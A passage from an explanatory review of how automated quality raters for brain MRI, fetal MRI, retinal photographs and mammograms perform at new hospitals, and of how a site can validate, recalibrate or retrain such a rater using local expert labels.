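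Agreement also varied widely across the team's 11 groups of scans. CAT12 did better than MRIQC in six groups, where its kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.59. MRIQC did better in the other five. CAT12 had a kappa of zero in two groups because it accepted every scan, but those groups contained only three bad scans in total.

Changing the threshold did not fix this. As the earlier Whitehall and General Electric examples showed, different groups needed opposite changes to MRIQC's threshold. Raising it helped in six of the 11 groups, lowering it helped in one, and neither helped in the other four. A stricter cut-off raised CAT12's overall kappa from 0.28 to 0.35. These gains are probably overstated, because the team tried the thresholds on the same scans it used to measure the improvement.

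### A classifier retrained on the same kind of patient

Bhalerao and colleagues then trained their own classifiers on 104 metrics, 68 from MRIQC and 36 from CAT12. They used 1,955 scans for training and 483 for testing, with every group represented in both sets.

| Rater | Balanced accuracy on the 483 test scans |
|---|---|
| CAT12 rating | 56.9% |
| Support vector machine, retrained | 67.4% |
| MRIQC, ready-made | 71.6% |
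| Random forest, retrained | 72.5% |
| Undersampling classifier, retrained | 87.7% |

The last of these builds decision trees one after another, each concentrating on the scans that earlier trees got wrong. For each tree, it randomly discards most of the good scans so that good and bad scans have about equal weight. Without that step, a classifier trained on these data can be right 93% of the time by accepting every scan.

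The retrained random forest had the same metrics and scans as the best classifier, but did only about one point better than the ready-made MRIQC. Much of the gain to 87.7% must therefore come from how the best classifier handles the rarity of bad scans. This handling also makes it reject more good scans, and the team says a person would need to check the rejections. The metrics contributed too, since the same classifier did worse in a further test with metrics from only one of the tools.

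The 87.7% is also the best result among 11 versions that used different numbers of metrics. Their average, 85.2%, is a safer figure. The test set had only 33 bad scans, so misclassifying one changes the balanced accuracy by 1.5 points. Performance was about the same for patients (87%) and healthy volunteers (88%), but the results for each diagnosis are based on only a handful of bad scans. The ADNI test set, for example, had two bad scans from people with dementia.

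Balanced accuracy fell to 78.2% when one site at a time was left out of training. The team also split the data by scanner type, which shows the effect of the hardware more clearly.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 3-tesla scanners | 1.5-tesla scanners | 80.4% |
| All Siemens scanners | Philips and General Electric scanners | 78.9% |
| 3-tesla Siemens scanners only | All other scanners | 73.8% |

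All the test scans in this table come from ADNI, and each training set also includes ADNI scans, so the analysts and their grading scale stayed the same while the scanners changed. Performance still fell substantially, which is evidence that scanner differences matter even when the experts don't change. The Siemens-trained version did better on Philips scanners (84%) than on General Electric ones (75%). The ready-made MRIQC reached only 64% to 68% on the same three tests.

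### A new dataset with a different idea of "bad"

The hardest test was MR-ART, the collection in which volunteers moved on purpose. Without local training scans, the retrained classifier had a balanced accuracy of only 55.9% there, lower than MRIQC (62.2%) and CAT12 (80.5%). It caught more of the bad scans than either tool but also rejected about 151 of the 238 good ones.

Different labelling standards may explain part of that. MR-ART labels a scan bad if a doctor could not use it for diagnosis, while research studies usually need better scans. The volunteers lay still for only 148 of the scans, so at least 90 of the 238 "good" scans come from people who were moving, and a rater trained to research standards could fairly reject those. But if the experts accepted nearly all the still scans, only about 90 of the good scans involved movement, so roughly 60 or more of the 151 rejections were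 of still scans, which the labelling difference may not explain. Bhalerao and colleagues also point out that MR-ART's organisers had removed faces with a different program, and that the volunteers were about 40 years younger than the people in the training data.

Adding six local scans (1% of MR-ART) raised balanced accuracy to 88.5%. Some of that gain probably came from learning the quality threshold MR-ART's raters used, rather than from learning to recognise movement on a new scanner. This gives a hospital with its own standard a reason to include local labels, though it doesn't show how many the hospital needs.

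### Five tools and 92 young people

*Validation of five automated structural MRI quality assessment tools against expert ratings* (Wong, 2026) used scans of 92 people aged 5 to 20 from the Healthy Brain Network, a research collection on mental health and learning disorders in young people. It compared FreeSurfer, MRIQC, CAT, BrainSuite (another package for analysing brain scans) and FSQC, which runs further checks on FreeSurfer's output. Wong registered the design and analysis in advance and has made the data and code public.

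All five tools gave the same results when run again. FreeSurfer, FSQC and CAT almost perfectly separated the scans that experts had passed from those they had failed. MRIQC also separated the two groups, but its metrics followed the expert ratings less closely. Wong suggests that MRIQC measures other aspects of quality. BrainSuite's measures did not correspond to the expert ratings at all.

CAT gave fairly high scores even to poor scans, so Wong recommends a stricter threshold for it. This fits the results in older people, where CAT12 accepted more scans than the experts did and improved with a stricter threshold. In both age groups, CAT seems to rank scans better than its default grades suggest.

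The near-perfect results need some caution because the sample is small and comes from a single research collection, which makes it weak evidence about new sites. Also, the tools that did best mostly measure how well software can divide the brain into tissues and reconstruct its surface. A tool that counts faults in the reconstructed surface has an advantage if experts judge scans with that surface in view, as the MRIQC experts did.

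Sorting scans into "pass" and "fail" is also easier than detecting faint movement. Joshua Roffman's team compared automated measures with its own ratings of more than 10,000 children's scans. According to Mass General, the team's hospital in Boston, most of the measures fell well short of what researchers need to avoid errors from subtle movement. The team found a cut-off for the number of holes in the reconstructed surface that came close to the manual ratings, but weak associations between the brain and behaviour remained prone to error even among fairly good scans. A tool can therefore do well in a test like Wong's and still let through scans that distort a study.

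### How developers have benchmarked their tools

A systematic review of the literature up to January 2023 found 18 algorithms for checking raw T1-weighted scans. Ten compared metrics with fixed cut-offs, three used classical machine learning and five used neural networks.

The reviewers used a standard checklist for prediction models and judged the outcome measure to be at high risk of bias in 16 of the 18 studies, mostly because it depended on visual ratings. Some papers did not say how many people had rated the scans, some relied on a single rater, and some did not describe the rating protocol clearly. When only one person rated the scans, a tool's reported accuracy partly reflects that person's judgment.

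Other developers avoided human ratings by damaging clean images with software, so they knew exactly which images were worse. This removes the disagreement between experts, but none of these developers explained why they had chosen their filters or how strong they had made them. A tool may detect artificial blur perfectly without anyone knowing how much real movement that blur represents.

Few developers tested their algorithms on independent data, and when they did, accuracy fell by about 11%. The reviewers attribute the drop to developers repeatedly adjusting their thresholds and models on the same scans they used to report performance. The studies also reported different measures, so nobody can rank the 18 algorithms by their published figures.

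The review also suggests counting "doubtful" scans as failures, which MRIQC does not do, so that people need to check only the scans that the software rejects. This would keep more borderline scans out of studies, but it might save little labour. With the 2017 labels, people would have to check 63% of ABIDE scans and 83% of DS030 scans even if the tool were perfect.

### What a sound validation contains

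A sound validation needs several raters, because comparing a tool with one person can't separate the tool's errors from that person's. *A Standardized Protocol for Efficient and Reliable Quality Control of Brain Registration* found that a panel of at least three experts, or 15 non-experts, gave reliable three-level ratings of brain alignment. The experts' combined ratings agreed with the combined ratings of 41 volunteers at a kappa of 0.76, compared with an average of 0.54 between individual experts. Untrained people may find artifacts harder to judge than alignment, so 15 non-experts may not be enough for artifact checks.

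Some raters should see some scans twice without knowing it, as in the work of Provins and colleagues. They also advise checking raters' calibration before and periodically during the work. One of their own raters drifted away from the others, but their plan had no rule for this, so they could only repeat the analysis without that person afterwards.

Researchers can also record how sure each rater was. In *Combining Citizen Science and Deep Learning to Amplify Expertise in Neuroimaging*, raters passed or failed each scan and gave their confidence from 1 to 5, and the reference labels came from the four best raters. Such labels are useful as long as the disputed scans stay in the test, since without them the tool is tested only on the easy cases.

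The rating criteria should be written down before rating starts. The four grades in the 2019 paper by Esteban and colleagues are a good model because they show what each scan can still be used for. The description of the rating process should also cover what the raters saw, such as whether faces had been removed from the scans and whether surface borders were visible, and how doubtful cases were handled.

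The test sites must supply no training scans, but the raters should not be divided by site. If one person labels hospital A and another labels hospital B, nobody can tell a scanner effect from a difference in the raters' standards. Esteban and colleagues avoided this within ABIDE by shuffling the scans before dividing them between their two experts, but they could not avoid it for DS030, which only one of the two rated. The *Reproducible Brain Charts* project, which pools several studies of brain development, went further and had people check every structural image by hand to get consistent ratings across all of them.

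*Quantitative assessment of structural image quality* shows that a design with most of these features is practical. Three highly trained raters scored 1,840 scans. The researchers used 1,065 scans from a study of young people in Philadelphia for training, 533 from the same study for a first test, and 242 scans of adults from a different scanner for a second. One weakness is that the last group differed from the others in age as well as scanner, so either difference could have caused a drop in performance.

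Studies should report results separately for each site, using a threshold fixed in advance, and give the numbers of good and bad scans. These numbers matter because bad scans are often scarce. If a rater detects five of the seven bad scans at a site, its sensitivity is 71%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 96%.

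## Do raters for other kinds of medical image fail in the same way?

Raters for fetal brain scans, retinal photographs and mammograms also perform poorly at some hospitals that supplied none of their training images. The most common problem is that the software's cutoff for an acceptable image differs from the experts'. The software is sometimes much stricter than the experts and sometimes accepts nearly every image.

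### Fetal brain MRI

A fetus moves during the scan, so hospitals take thick single slices quickly, repeat the whole stack from several directions, and use software to combine the stacks into one three-dimensional image. A few bad stacks can ruin that image, even when the software has a step for discarding faulty slices. MRIQC can't check the stacks because it assumes, among other things, that air surrounds the head.

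In *FetMRQC*, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) built a rater for this purpose. They gathered 1,649 stacks from 233 fetuses and 13 scanners at hospitals in Lausanne, Barcelona, Zürich and Marseille. Two people scored the stacks from 0 to 4 for how useful they were for building the combined image. About a third scored below 1, which counted as bad. On the 211 stacks that both people rated, kappa was 0.58, close to the figures for adult scans.

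FetMRQC computes 166 metrics for each stack and passes them to a random forest, along with a marker for each metric that records whether its calculation failed. The forest can therefore distinguish failed calculations from real measurements. MRIQC's forest receives a placeholder of −1 when a calculation fails, with no separate marker.

The team then tested the rater in three settings. They first held out some of the fetuses but kept every scanner in the training data. Next they left out one scanner at a time. Last, they used 398 stacks that they had not used in development, including all those from Marseille.

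| Test | Weighted F1 | Weighted F1, worst group | AUC | Good stacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fetuses, familiar scanners | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 94% |
| One scanner left out | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 86% |
| Stacks kept out of development | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 91% |

The F1 score for good stacks combines the share of stacks rated good that are good with the share of good stacks that the rater identifies. The weighted F1 score averages this with the equivalent score for bad stacks according to how common each kind is, so it depends on the share of bad stacks. A program that accepted every stack would score about 0.52 across the three hospitals that supplied training data, but 0.70 in Marseille, where only a fifth of the stacks were bad. The small rise from 0.80 to 0.82 in the last test therefore doesn't show that the rater had recovered. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the share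 of bad stacks, fell to 0.77.

The last test also combined 203 stacks from Marseille with 195 from new scanners at the other hospitals. FetMRQC did about as well on those new scanners as on the ones in its training data, but poorly in Marseille. Time pressure there limited each patient to three stacks, and the fine resolution within each slice made the images noisier. Differences between raters can't explain much of the failure, because the person who rated the Marseille stacks had also rated most of the training stacks.

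FetMRQC reports better transfer than the adult tools partly because its test was less demanding. The test left out one scanner, but other scanners from the same hospital usually stayed in the training data, along with similar patients and the same scanning habits. Leaving out an ABIDE site removes all of these. FetMRQC's AUC of 0.89 in that test may also be too high, since a supplementary comparison in the paper gives 0.78 for what appears to be the same random forest and the same test, although the F1 score hardly differs.

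Even so, FetMRQC has some advantages. Its training data were varied, and Sanchez and colleagues tested how much that mattered by training on random subsets. In the worst of 20 repetitions, training on 100 stacks from seven scanners worked about as well as training on 700 stacks from four. They conclude that a team with little time for labelling should label stacks from many scanners. The choice of metrics may also have helped. Three that ranked near the top were the consistency of brightness from slice to slice, brain volume, and the jaggedness of the brain's outline across slices. The last two describe shape, so a scanner's brightness scale should have little direct effect on them.

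Here too, neither rescaling the metrics by patient, scanner and hospital nor using ComBat gave a significant improvement when the team left out one scanner at a time. With only eight scanners, they could have missed a modest gain. They suspect that these corrections removed real differences in quality. The raters' scores support this, with 49% of the stacks from Zürich rated bad, compared with 26% from Lausanne.

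Two existing neural networks, each trained on one hospital's data, gave erratic results from scanner to scanner, and the team could not train their own network to beat the forest. But the forest was much less successful at giving stacks a precise grade between 0 and 4. Its predictions explained 60% of the variation in grades for new fetuses, 45% when a scanner was new, and 35% in the last test, where giving every stack its patient's average grade would have explained 41%.

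### Retinal photographs

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. Screening programmes photograph the retina to find this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, while doctors can still treat it. Software can now read the photographs, but it usually checks their quality first and gives no diagnosis if they fail. Wrongly rejecting a photograph therefore affects the patient directly, whereas in a brain study the researchers usually lose only a scan.

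Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, saw this happen in Thailand when they observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used Google's software. They describe a tension between the software's quality thresholds and the images that clinics with few resources could produce. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 MIT Technology Review report on the study, Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, and patients could wait ten weeks for a reading. The software was meant to provide one in ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

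But its developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject anything below a certain standard. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses lost time trying to retake or edit the photographs, and were frustrated when they could see no disease in a rejected image. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that 8% to 39% of images were rejected in the Thai deployment, so the rejection rate probably varied a lot from place to place.

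The field study doesn't settle whether the software was right that many of the images were poor, but a later study in India compares the software's rejections with those of specialists. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) sampled 4,537 photographs from 45 sites that had used Google's system with three makes of camera. The software classed 947 (20.9%) as ungradable for retinopathy, while the specialists classed 596 (13.1%) as ungradable. The specialists could therefore read at least 351 (37%) of the images that the software rejected.

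The developers had deliberately set the quality threshold this high so that the part of the system that looks for disease would receive clear images, and it then found 97% of the severe cases among the gradable photographs. Clinics referred the patients whose images failed, so severe disease did not go unnoticed, but this led to many extra appointments, mainly for older people. The software rejected 32.5% of the images from people over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients. Brant and colleagues suggest cataracts and pupils that don't open fully as likely reasons, and note that each institution could in principle have its own threshold.

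Two products can also rate the same photographs very differently. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) ran IDx-DR and RetCAD on images from 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre, taken without drops to widen the pupils. IDx-DR rejected the images of 438 patients (25.5%) for poor quality, while RetCAD flagged those of 120 (7.0%). RetCAD's lower count does not necessarily mean it rated quality better, because an ophthalmologist who viewed the same photographs found those of about 400 patients unusable, close to IDx-DR's total.

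RetCAD seems to have missed many unusable images because its threshold was too low. It scores quality from 0 to 100 and flags images below 25, but the images an ophthalmologist called uninterpretable scored about 32 on average. Its scores followed the ophthalmologist's ratings fairly well, so a higher threshold would probably have caught many more unusable images.

The rejections also change how accurate the diagnosis appears. IDx-DR found 90% of the patients with more than mild retinopathy if only those with a result are counted, but 53% if all of them are. The lower figure treats patients without a result as missed cases, although in practice a doctor would examine them. The number of patients doctors would still have to examine is a fairer measure, and for IDx-DR it was 900 of the 1,716.

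At a health centre in Punjab, the software made the opposite mistake and accepted photographs it should have rejected. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) compares three products and describes how the best one performed after it was installed there. Experts judged 50 of the 686 photographed eyes ungradable, but the software rejected only four, a sensitivity of 8%. Cataracts clouded 21 of the 50 eyes, and the software rejected none of those 21. The study reports a kappa of 0.69 for image quality, but its own counts give about 0.14. A patient with a clouded eye could therefore get a diagnosis from a photograph that the experts considered unreadable.

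The photographer and the room matter as much as the software. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, describes a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. A trained photographer took the pictures in the specialist clinics, while medical assistants took them in primary care. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* reports that 99.8% of 1,996 images were gradable in a programme that used one camera model and the same lighting. A rater that works well in such a programme has been tested on very few bad images.

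### Changing the camera

These deployments change the camera, the staff and the patients at the same time. *EFIQA* (Wang, Morano and colleagues, 2026) tested existing quality classifiers on public collections of retinal photographs from different devices. The table gives the balanced accuracy of three classifiers trained on other images.

| Classifier | Tabletop and portable cameras (802 images) | Smartphones (5,164 images) | Images with cropped edges (194 images) |
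|---|---|---|---|
| MCF-Net | 85.5% | 80.0% | 94.0% |
| FGR-Net | 88.7% | 80.3% | 97.2% |
| AutoMorph | 87.2% | 74.1% | 50.0% |

AutoMorph's 50% is no better than accepting every image, and its other scores on that collection suggest that it did accept them all. The task was easy, since the good images were nearly perfect and the bad ones severely damaged. Wang and colleagues think AutoMorph failed because of the images' shape. A retinal photograph is normally a bright disc on a black background, but these had been cropped to rectangles. Missing air around the head causes similar problems in adult brain MRI.

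AutoMorph failed in a different way on the smartphone photographs. It ranked them well, with the best AUC of the three (0.94), but it had the lowest balanced accuracy because its cut-off was far too strict for these labels. Its scores imply that it rejected nearly all the bad images and about half of the good ones. The people who labelled the collection had accepted 95% of the photographs, although most had minor faults.

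Wang and colleagues argue that modern networks cope with a change of camera but not with a change in what counts as a good image. The smartphone result fits that view, but the cropped images show that networks can also fail on appearance alone. Wang and colleagues' rater, EFIQA, needs no quality labels for its main training. One network first learns to restore parts that the researchers have hidden in maps of the blood vessels from good photographs. Given a new photograph, it tends to fill in vessels where they should be visible but are not, and a second network learns to find such regions directly from the image.

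EFIQA's balanced accuracy averaged 90.8% across the three collections, compared with 88.8% for FGR-Net. The comparison favours EFIQA somewhat, because the team fitted its threshold and the weight of each image region to labels from each collection, while MCF-Net and AutoMorph kept their built-in rules. With a fitted threshold, measuring only how much of the image showed vessels gave 86.3% on the first collection, about as good as the trained classifiers. A simple measurement with a clear meaning can apparently work well if someone sets the cut-off locally.

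### Mammography

In mammography, quality depends heavily on how the radiographer positions the breast, because tissue left out of the image can contain a tumour. Many screening programmes grade each image as perfect, good, moderate or inadequate, using rules about the nipple, the chest muscle and the fold beneath the breast. The radiographer takes one view of each breast from above and one at an angle from the side.

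In *AI-based image quality assessment of positioning in mammography*, Santner, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype that grades images in this way. Its developers had trained it on 12,000 images from seven European institutions, taken on machines from six manufacturers. The test set contained 800 images from 200 examinations at 13 sites in Austria and Switzerland, taken on machines from three manufacturers. Three expert radiographers graded every test image separately, and the team combined their grades into a consensus.

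The experts' consensus was that 107 of the 800 images were inadequate. The software graded 26 images inadequate, but only 13 of these were among the 107, a sensitivity of 12%. It missed all 47 inadequate views from above and graded 12 of them good. The software was a prototype that could not yet detect skin folds or blur, but this explains only a small part of the misses, because the experts found only 13 images inadequate for skin folds. The software also graded the inner edge of the breast perfect in all 400 views from above, while the experts graded it moderate or inadequate in 72 of them.

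Kappa for the overall grade was 0.14 for views from above and 0.25 for angled views, or 0.41 and 0.38 with partial credit for near misses. But the human standard was unreliable, as the three radiographers gave the same grade to only 31% of the images.

The study has no matching result from the hospitals that supplied the training images, so we can't tell how much the change of hospital lowered the scores. The design of the software suggests another cause. Its network locates the nipple, the muscle and other landmarks, and fixed rules turn the lengths and angles measured from them into a grade. In the developer's own tests, the measurements were accurate to about 2 mm and 2 degrees. If they were nearly as accurate in Austria and Switzerland, much of the disagreement must have come from the rules.

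*Comparison of two automated PGMI-based software tools for breast positioning quality assessment* (Gennaro, Trazzi and colleagues, 2026) supports that suspicion. It compared two commercial products, Volpara Lab and b-box plus, on the same 3,112 mammogram views of 778 women. The products gave the same grade to 48.2% of the views, and kappa was 0.044 even with partial credit for near misses. Volpara Lab graded 0.7% of the views inadequate, and b-box plus 10.9%. For the densest breasts, those rates were 0.6% and 21.0%.

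Both products graded the same patients on the same scanners, so the gap between their grades must come from the products themselves. Volpara Lab reads the raw data from the machine, while b-box plus reads the processed picture. They also apply different rules. Volpara Lab faults a nipple that points 5 degrees or more to one side, while b-box plus allows 25. If one hospital used Volpara Lab and another used b-box plus, their quality statistics would differ greatly even if their radiographers worked equally well. The study has no expert grades yet, so it can't show which product is closer to the truth. All the women were about 45 and had been called back for further tests, and the gap might be smaller in an ordinary screening population.

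Evidence from other hospitals is still scarce in this field. According to *From Standard Establishment to Precision Intelligence*, a 2026 review, earlier deep learning studies of positioning quality used data from only one or two centres, and their models depended heavily on particular manufacturers and protocols.

### One model for many organs

If training on varied images helps, a single model for many kinds of scan might be more reliable on new scanners. In *MedIQA*, Xun, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on about 15,000 scans, including CT, MRI and retinal photographs. It first learned to predict each CT scan's radiation dose and each MRI scan's magnet strength, and then expert quality scores.

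MedIQA ranked images much as the experts did on most of its tests. The rank correlation was 0.98 for abdominal CT images with simulated low doses, 0.87 for T1-weighted brain scans, 0.85 for retinal photographs and 0.71 for chest CT. On every test it beat the general-purpose networks the team compared it with. But Xun and colleagues split their data 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets, so the test images came from the same collections as the training images. As with random splits of ABIDE, the scores are weak evidence of how well the model would work at a hospital outside those collections. They do show that one model can learn several kinds of quality score, which is useful.

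The first stage of training might cause problems at a new site. It trains the model to treat a stronger magnet as a sign of a better image, which is true on average. But a sharp 1.5-tesla scan may be more usable than a 3-tesla scan of a patient who moved. A model that has learned to recognise the type of scanner could therefore rate 3-tesla scans too high and 1.5-tesla scans too low. Testing this would require leaving whole scanners out of the training data.

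### What the cases have in common, and what belongs to MRI

The table compares how many images each rater rejected with how many the experts rejected. It includes MRIQC's 2017 test on DS030. The German figures count patients instead of images.

| Rater and setting | Rejected by the rater | Rejected by experts |
|---|---|---|
| MRIQC, adult brain MRI (DS030) | 12% | 28% |
| Google's system, retinal photographs, India | 21% | 13% |
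| IDx-DR, retinal photographs, Germany | 26% | 23% |
| RetCAD, retinal photographs, Germany | 7% | 23% |
| Retinal software, Punjab | 0.6% | 7% |
| Mammography prototype, Austria and Switzerland | 3% | 13% |

Every rater in the table except IDx-DR rejected a much larger or much smaller share of images than the experts did, and IDx-DR's similar share doesn't guarantee that it agreed with them on individual images. Because the errors go in both directions, no general correction, such as lowering every threshold, would fix them. The reasons also vary: Google chose a strict threshold on purpose, the mammography products follow different rules, and MRIQC was used on images with a kind of ghost that was new to it. But each rater's cut-off reflects somebody else's images or somebody else's idea of an acceptable one. A rater may still rank the images well, as AutoMorph did with the smartphone photographs,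 but FetMRQC in Marseille and MRIQC on DS030 show that the ranking can get worse too.

The shift in normal metric values between scanners is more specific to MRI, because brightness in an ordinary MRI scan has no fixed unit. CT has a fixed scale, on which water is 0 and air is about −1,000. Mammography software measures positioning in millimetres and degrees, and a retinal vessel is either visible or not. Raters for these images have less need for a median from the new site, so they largely avoid the problems that mixed batches and single scans cause for site-wise normalisation.

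Raters for other kinds of medical image can also fail when the image itself changes, as the cropped retinal photographs show. Some MRI metrics, however, don't depend on brightness. For example, when a fetus moves, the outline of its brain jumps from slice to slice, whatever units the scanner uses.

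## What should a hospital or study check before relying on a rater?

MRIQC no longer includes its own quality rater, mriqc_clf. In the mailing-list thread *how to use mriqc_clf in docker* (Renjie, 2017), MRIQC's lead developer, Oscar Esteban, wrote that the team had found "several important issues" with the rater and had removed it in version 0.9.3 until they could test it well. It was back by August 2017, but by January 2022 it was crashing because MRIQC's code for loading the model called a part of scikit-learn that the installed version didn't contain. That March, Esteban explained in the same thread that MRIQC lacked the resources to keep the rater up to date, so the team had split it off into a separate project, MRIQC-learn. According to MRIQC's changelog, release 22.0.0 removed the rater's code and data from the main program on 3 May 2022.

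The stated reason was maintenance, not poor accuracy at new sites. But in a 2024 conference abstract, *QA/QC of the unprocessed anatomical, functional, and diffusion MRI data*, developers Provins and Esteban write that automated decisions are not yet sensitive and specific enough for people to adopt them reliably.

MRIQC-learn, the replacement, has been hard to use. A pinned notice on the mriqc-users mailing list directs people to it, but when Norbom (2022) asked there for documentation on how to implement it, the only reply came ten months later, from another user who wanted a tutorial. Ecosyste.ms' *nipreps/mriqc-learn issues and pull requests*, an index of the project's open problems, lists a request for documentation, an out-of-date tutorial and a question about how to choose the cut-off. PyPI's *mriqc-learn* page offers version 0.0.3 and describes it only as a spin-off of the old rater.

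MRIQC's developers currently advise users to inspect the report for every scan by eye, which takes one to five minutes per scan (Hagen, Provins and colleagues, 2024, *Quality assessment and control of unprocessed anatomical, functional, and diffusion MRI*). For large datasets, users can train a classifier on their own ratings as an optional last step, but the developers warn that it may not work at another site.

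Some users look for another ready-made classifier instead. When ARIEL_VINA asked for one in the forum thread *fMRIprep Automatic Output QC Assessment*, another member supplied a trained model from the 2019 citizen-science study described earlier. According to Hagen and colleagues, that study used 722 brain images from a single site. This model needs the same local check as an old copy of mriqc_clf.

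### Label a local sample

The check starts with expert ratings of the hospital's own scans. The number of bad scans in the sample determines how precisely it measures sensitivity. If s is the expected sensitivity and d the acceptable error either way, the number of bad scans needed for a 95% confidence interval is about

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

Estimating a sensitivity near 0.80 to within 0.10, with 95% confidence, takes about 62 bad scans (3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01). Nobody knows in advance which scans are bad, so the raters have to label enough scans to find 62. If 13% of scans are bad, as in the French CATI collection, they have to label about 475.

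| Share of scans that are bad | Scans to label | One person's time, at 1 to 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,240 | 21 to 103 hours |
| 13% | 475 | 8 to 40 hours |
| 30% | 207 | 3 to 17 hours |

A second rater doubles the time. Achieving the same precision takes 96 bad scans if the sensitivity is near 0.50, which is more typical of MRIQC at a new site.

A much smaller sample can show that a rater is inadequate. If 13% of scans are bad, about 150 scans would contain 20 bad ones. If the rater catches only eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 22% to 61%, so the hospital can rule out a sensitivity of 80% and stop testing. If it catches 16, the interval runs from 58% to 92%, and the hospital needs more labels before it can trust the rater.

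Labelling only suspicious scans saves time but can make a rater's sensitivity look higher than it is. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 scans, 260 of them bad, and the rater rejects 208 of the bad scans and 174 good ones. Its sensitivity is 80%. If the hospital labelled only about 115 of the 382 rejected scans, it would find about 62 bad ones, all of which the rater had caught, so the sensitivity would appear to be 100%. Choosing scans by other clues, such as a technician's note that the patient moved, avoids this problem but still favours obvious faults, which are easier to catch.

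The hospital can correct the bias by also labelling a random sample of the accepted scans and weighting the results. If it labels 60 rejected and 340 accepted scans, it should find about 33 bad ones in the first group and 11 in the second. Scaling these up to the full groups gives 33 × 382/60 = 210 bad scans caught and 11 × 1,618/340 = 52 missed, so the sensitivity is 210/262, or 0.80, which is correct. The margin of error is again about 0.10, so 400 labels give the precision that would otherwise take 475. The reduction is small because the uncertainty comes mostly from the missed scans, which are rare among the accepted ones. Selecting suspicious scans reduces the number of labels much more when the aim is to collect bad examples for retraining.

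Hagen and colleagues also advise writing the exclusion criteria before rating begins, because a scan that is unusable for one analysis may be fine for another. They recommend more than one rater where possible, a random viewing order, constant screen conditions and, where available, scans that still include the face. The people labelling the scans should not see the automated score, since it could influence their judgement.

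### Reset the threshold or retrain

The labelled scans may show that the rater ranks scans well but uses the wrong cut-off. The hospital can then sort its bad scans by score and choose a cut-off that catches, say, 90% of them. It can't reuse another site's cut-off, since the best cut-off for one MRIQC random forest ranged from 0.25 to 0.8 across French sites.

A cut-off chosen from few bad scans is unreliable. If a hospital has 62 bad scans and sets the cut-off to catch 56 of them, it would probably catch between 80% and 95% of the bad scans that come later. If the hospital has only ten bad scans and the cut-off catches nine, the range is about 55% to 97%. These figures assume that the scanner and patients stay the same.

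Most standard recalibration methods are no substitute, because they leave every verdict at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged. Temperature scaling, one of the methods Roschewitz and colleagues compared, divides a network's raw output by a positive constant. With two classes, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a raw output of zero, so the division never moves a score across the threshold.

If the rater ranks local scans poorly, changing the threshold won't fix the problem, and the hospital has to retrain the rater. Esteban and colleagues proposed this in 2017, when they released their quality ratings partly so that MRI users could train on a subset of their own images and customise the rater for their site. In the study of older people's scans, adding just six labelled scans from MR-ART greatly improved the results on that dataset.

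Provins and Esteban retrained a classifier on repeated scans of one volunteer, all taken with the same protocol. Two experts rated the images, which included 40 T1-weighted scans. The retrained classifier improved on the original model's 83% accuracy, but the abstract doesn't give the new figure. Because the data came from only one person, the result is weak evidence for a clinic whose patients differ in age and illness.

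Retraining also uses up labels. If a hospital trains on 40 of its 62 bad scans, it has 22 left for testing, and the margin of error on a sensitivity of 0.80 widens to about 0.17. Cross-validation makes better use of the labels, as long as all scans of the same patient stay in the same fold. Resetting the threshold takes less work and needs no programming, so it makes sense to try it first if the local AUC is good.

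### Let the rater choose what people look at

If no fixed cut-off is safe, the hospital can use the scores to decide which scans a person reviews. How well this works depends on the AUC. The table assumes that 13% of scans are bad and that the scores of good and bad scans follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUC at the site | Bad scans caught by reviewing the worst-ranked fifth | Scans to review to catch 90% of bad ones |
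|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 41% | 73% |
| 0.80 | 56% | 58% |
| 0.90 | 74% | 38% |

At an AUC of 0.70, which is typical of an unseen site, reviewing the fifth of scans that the rater ranks worst would catch more bad scans than reviewing a random fifth, which would catch 20% of them. But it would still miss more than half, and a hospital that wanted to catch nearly all of them would have to review about three quarters of its scans.

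Real results are similar. In the 2017 test on DS030, where the AUC was 0.71, MRIQC rejected the 12% of scans it ranked worst, which included 28% of the bad ones, compared with 24% from the same bell-curve calculation. In the older people's scans, the 8% that MRIQC rejected included about 38% of the bad ones.

In the HBCD Study, a large American project on early brain development, software checks every scan and people look only at those that fail, according to *HBCD MR Quality Control Procedures*. The study acknowledges that some artifacts may be missed. Reviewers can recover good scans that the software wrongly rejects, but they don't see the bad scans it accepts, which are the more common problem with MRIQC at new sites. A hospital that copies this arrangement should therefore also review a random sample of the accepted scans.

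Reviewing the worst-ranked scans first conflicts with the advice to rate in random order, because reviewers who know that a scan is suspicious may judge it more harshly. Shuffling the suspicious scans with the random sample of accepted ones solves this problem. The hospital can also use these reviews to calculate the weighted estimate of sensitivity described above, so it can keep checking the rater through work it is already doing.

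### Check whether the scans resemble the training data

A hospital can compare its scans with the training data before anyone has labelled them. This comparison is useful because a random forest does not flag scans that are unlike anything it was trained on. If the lowest contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR) in training was 1.2, the forest treats a CNR of 0.3 the same as 1.2, because both fall on the same side of every cut-point.

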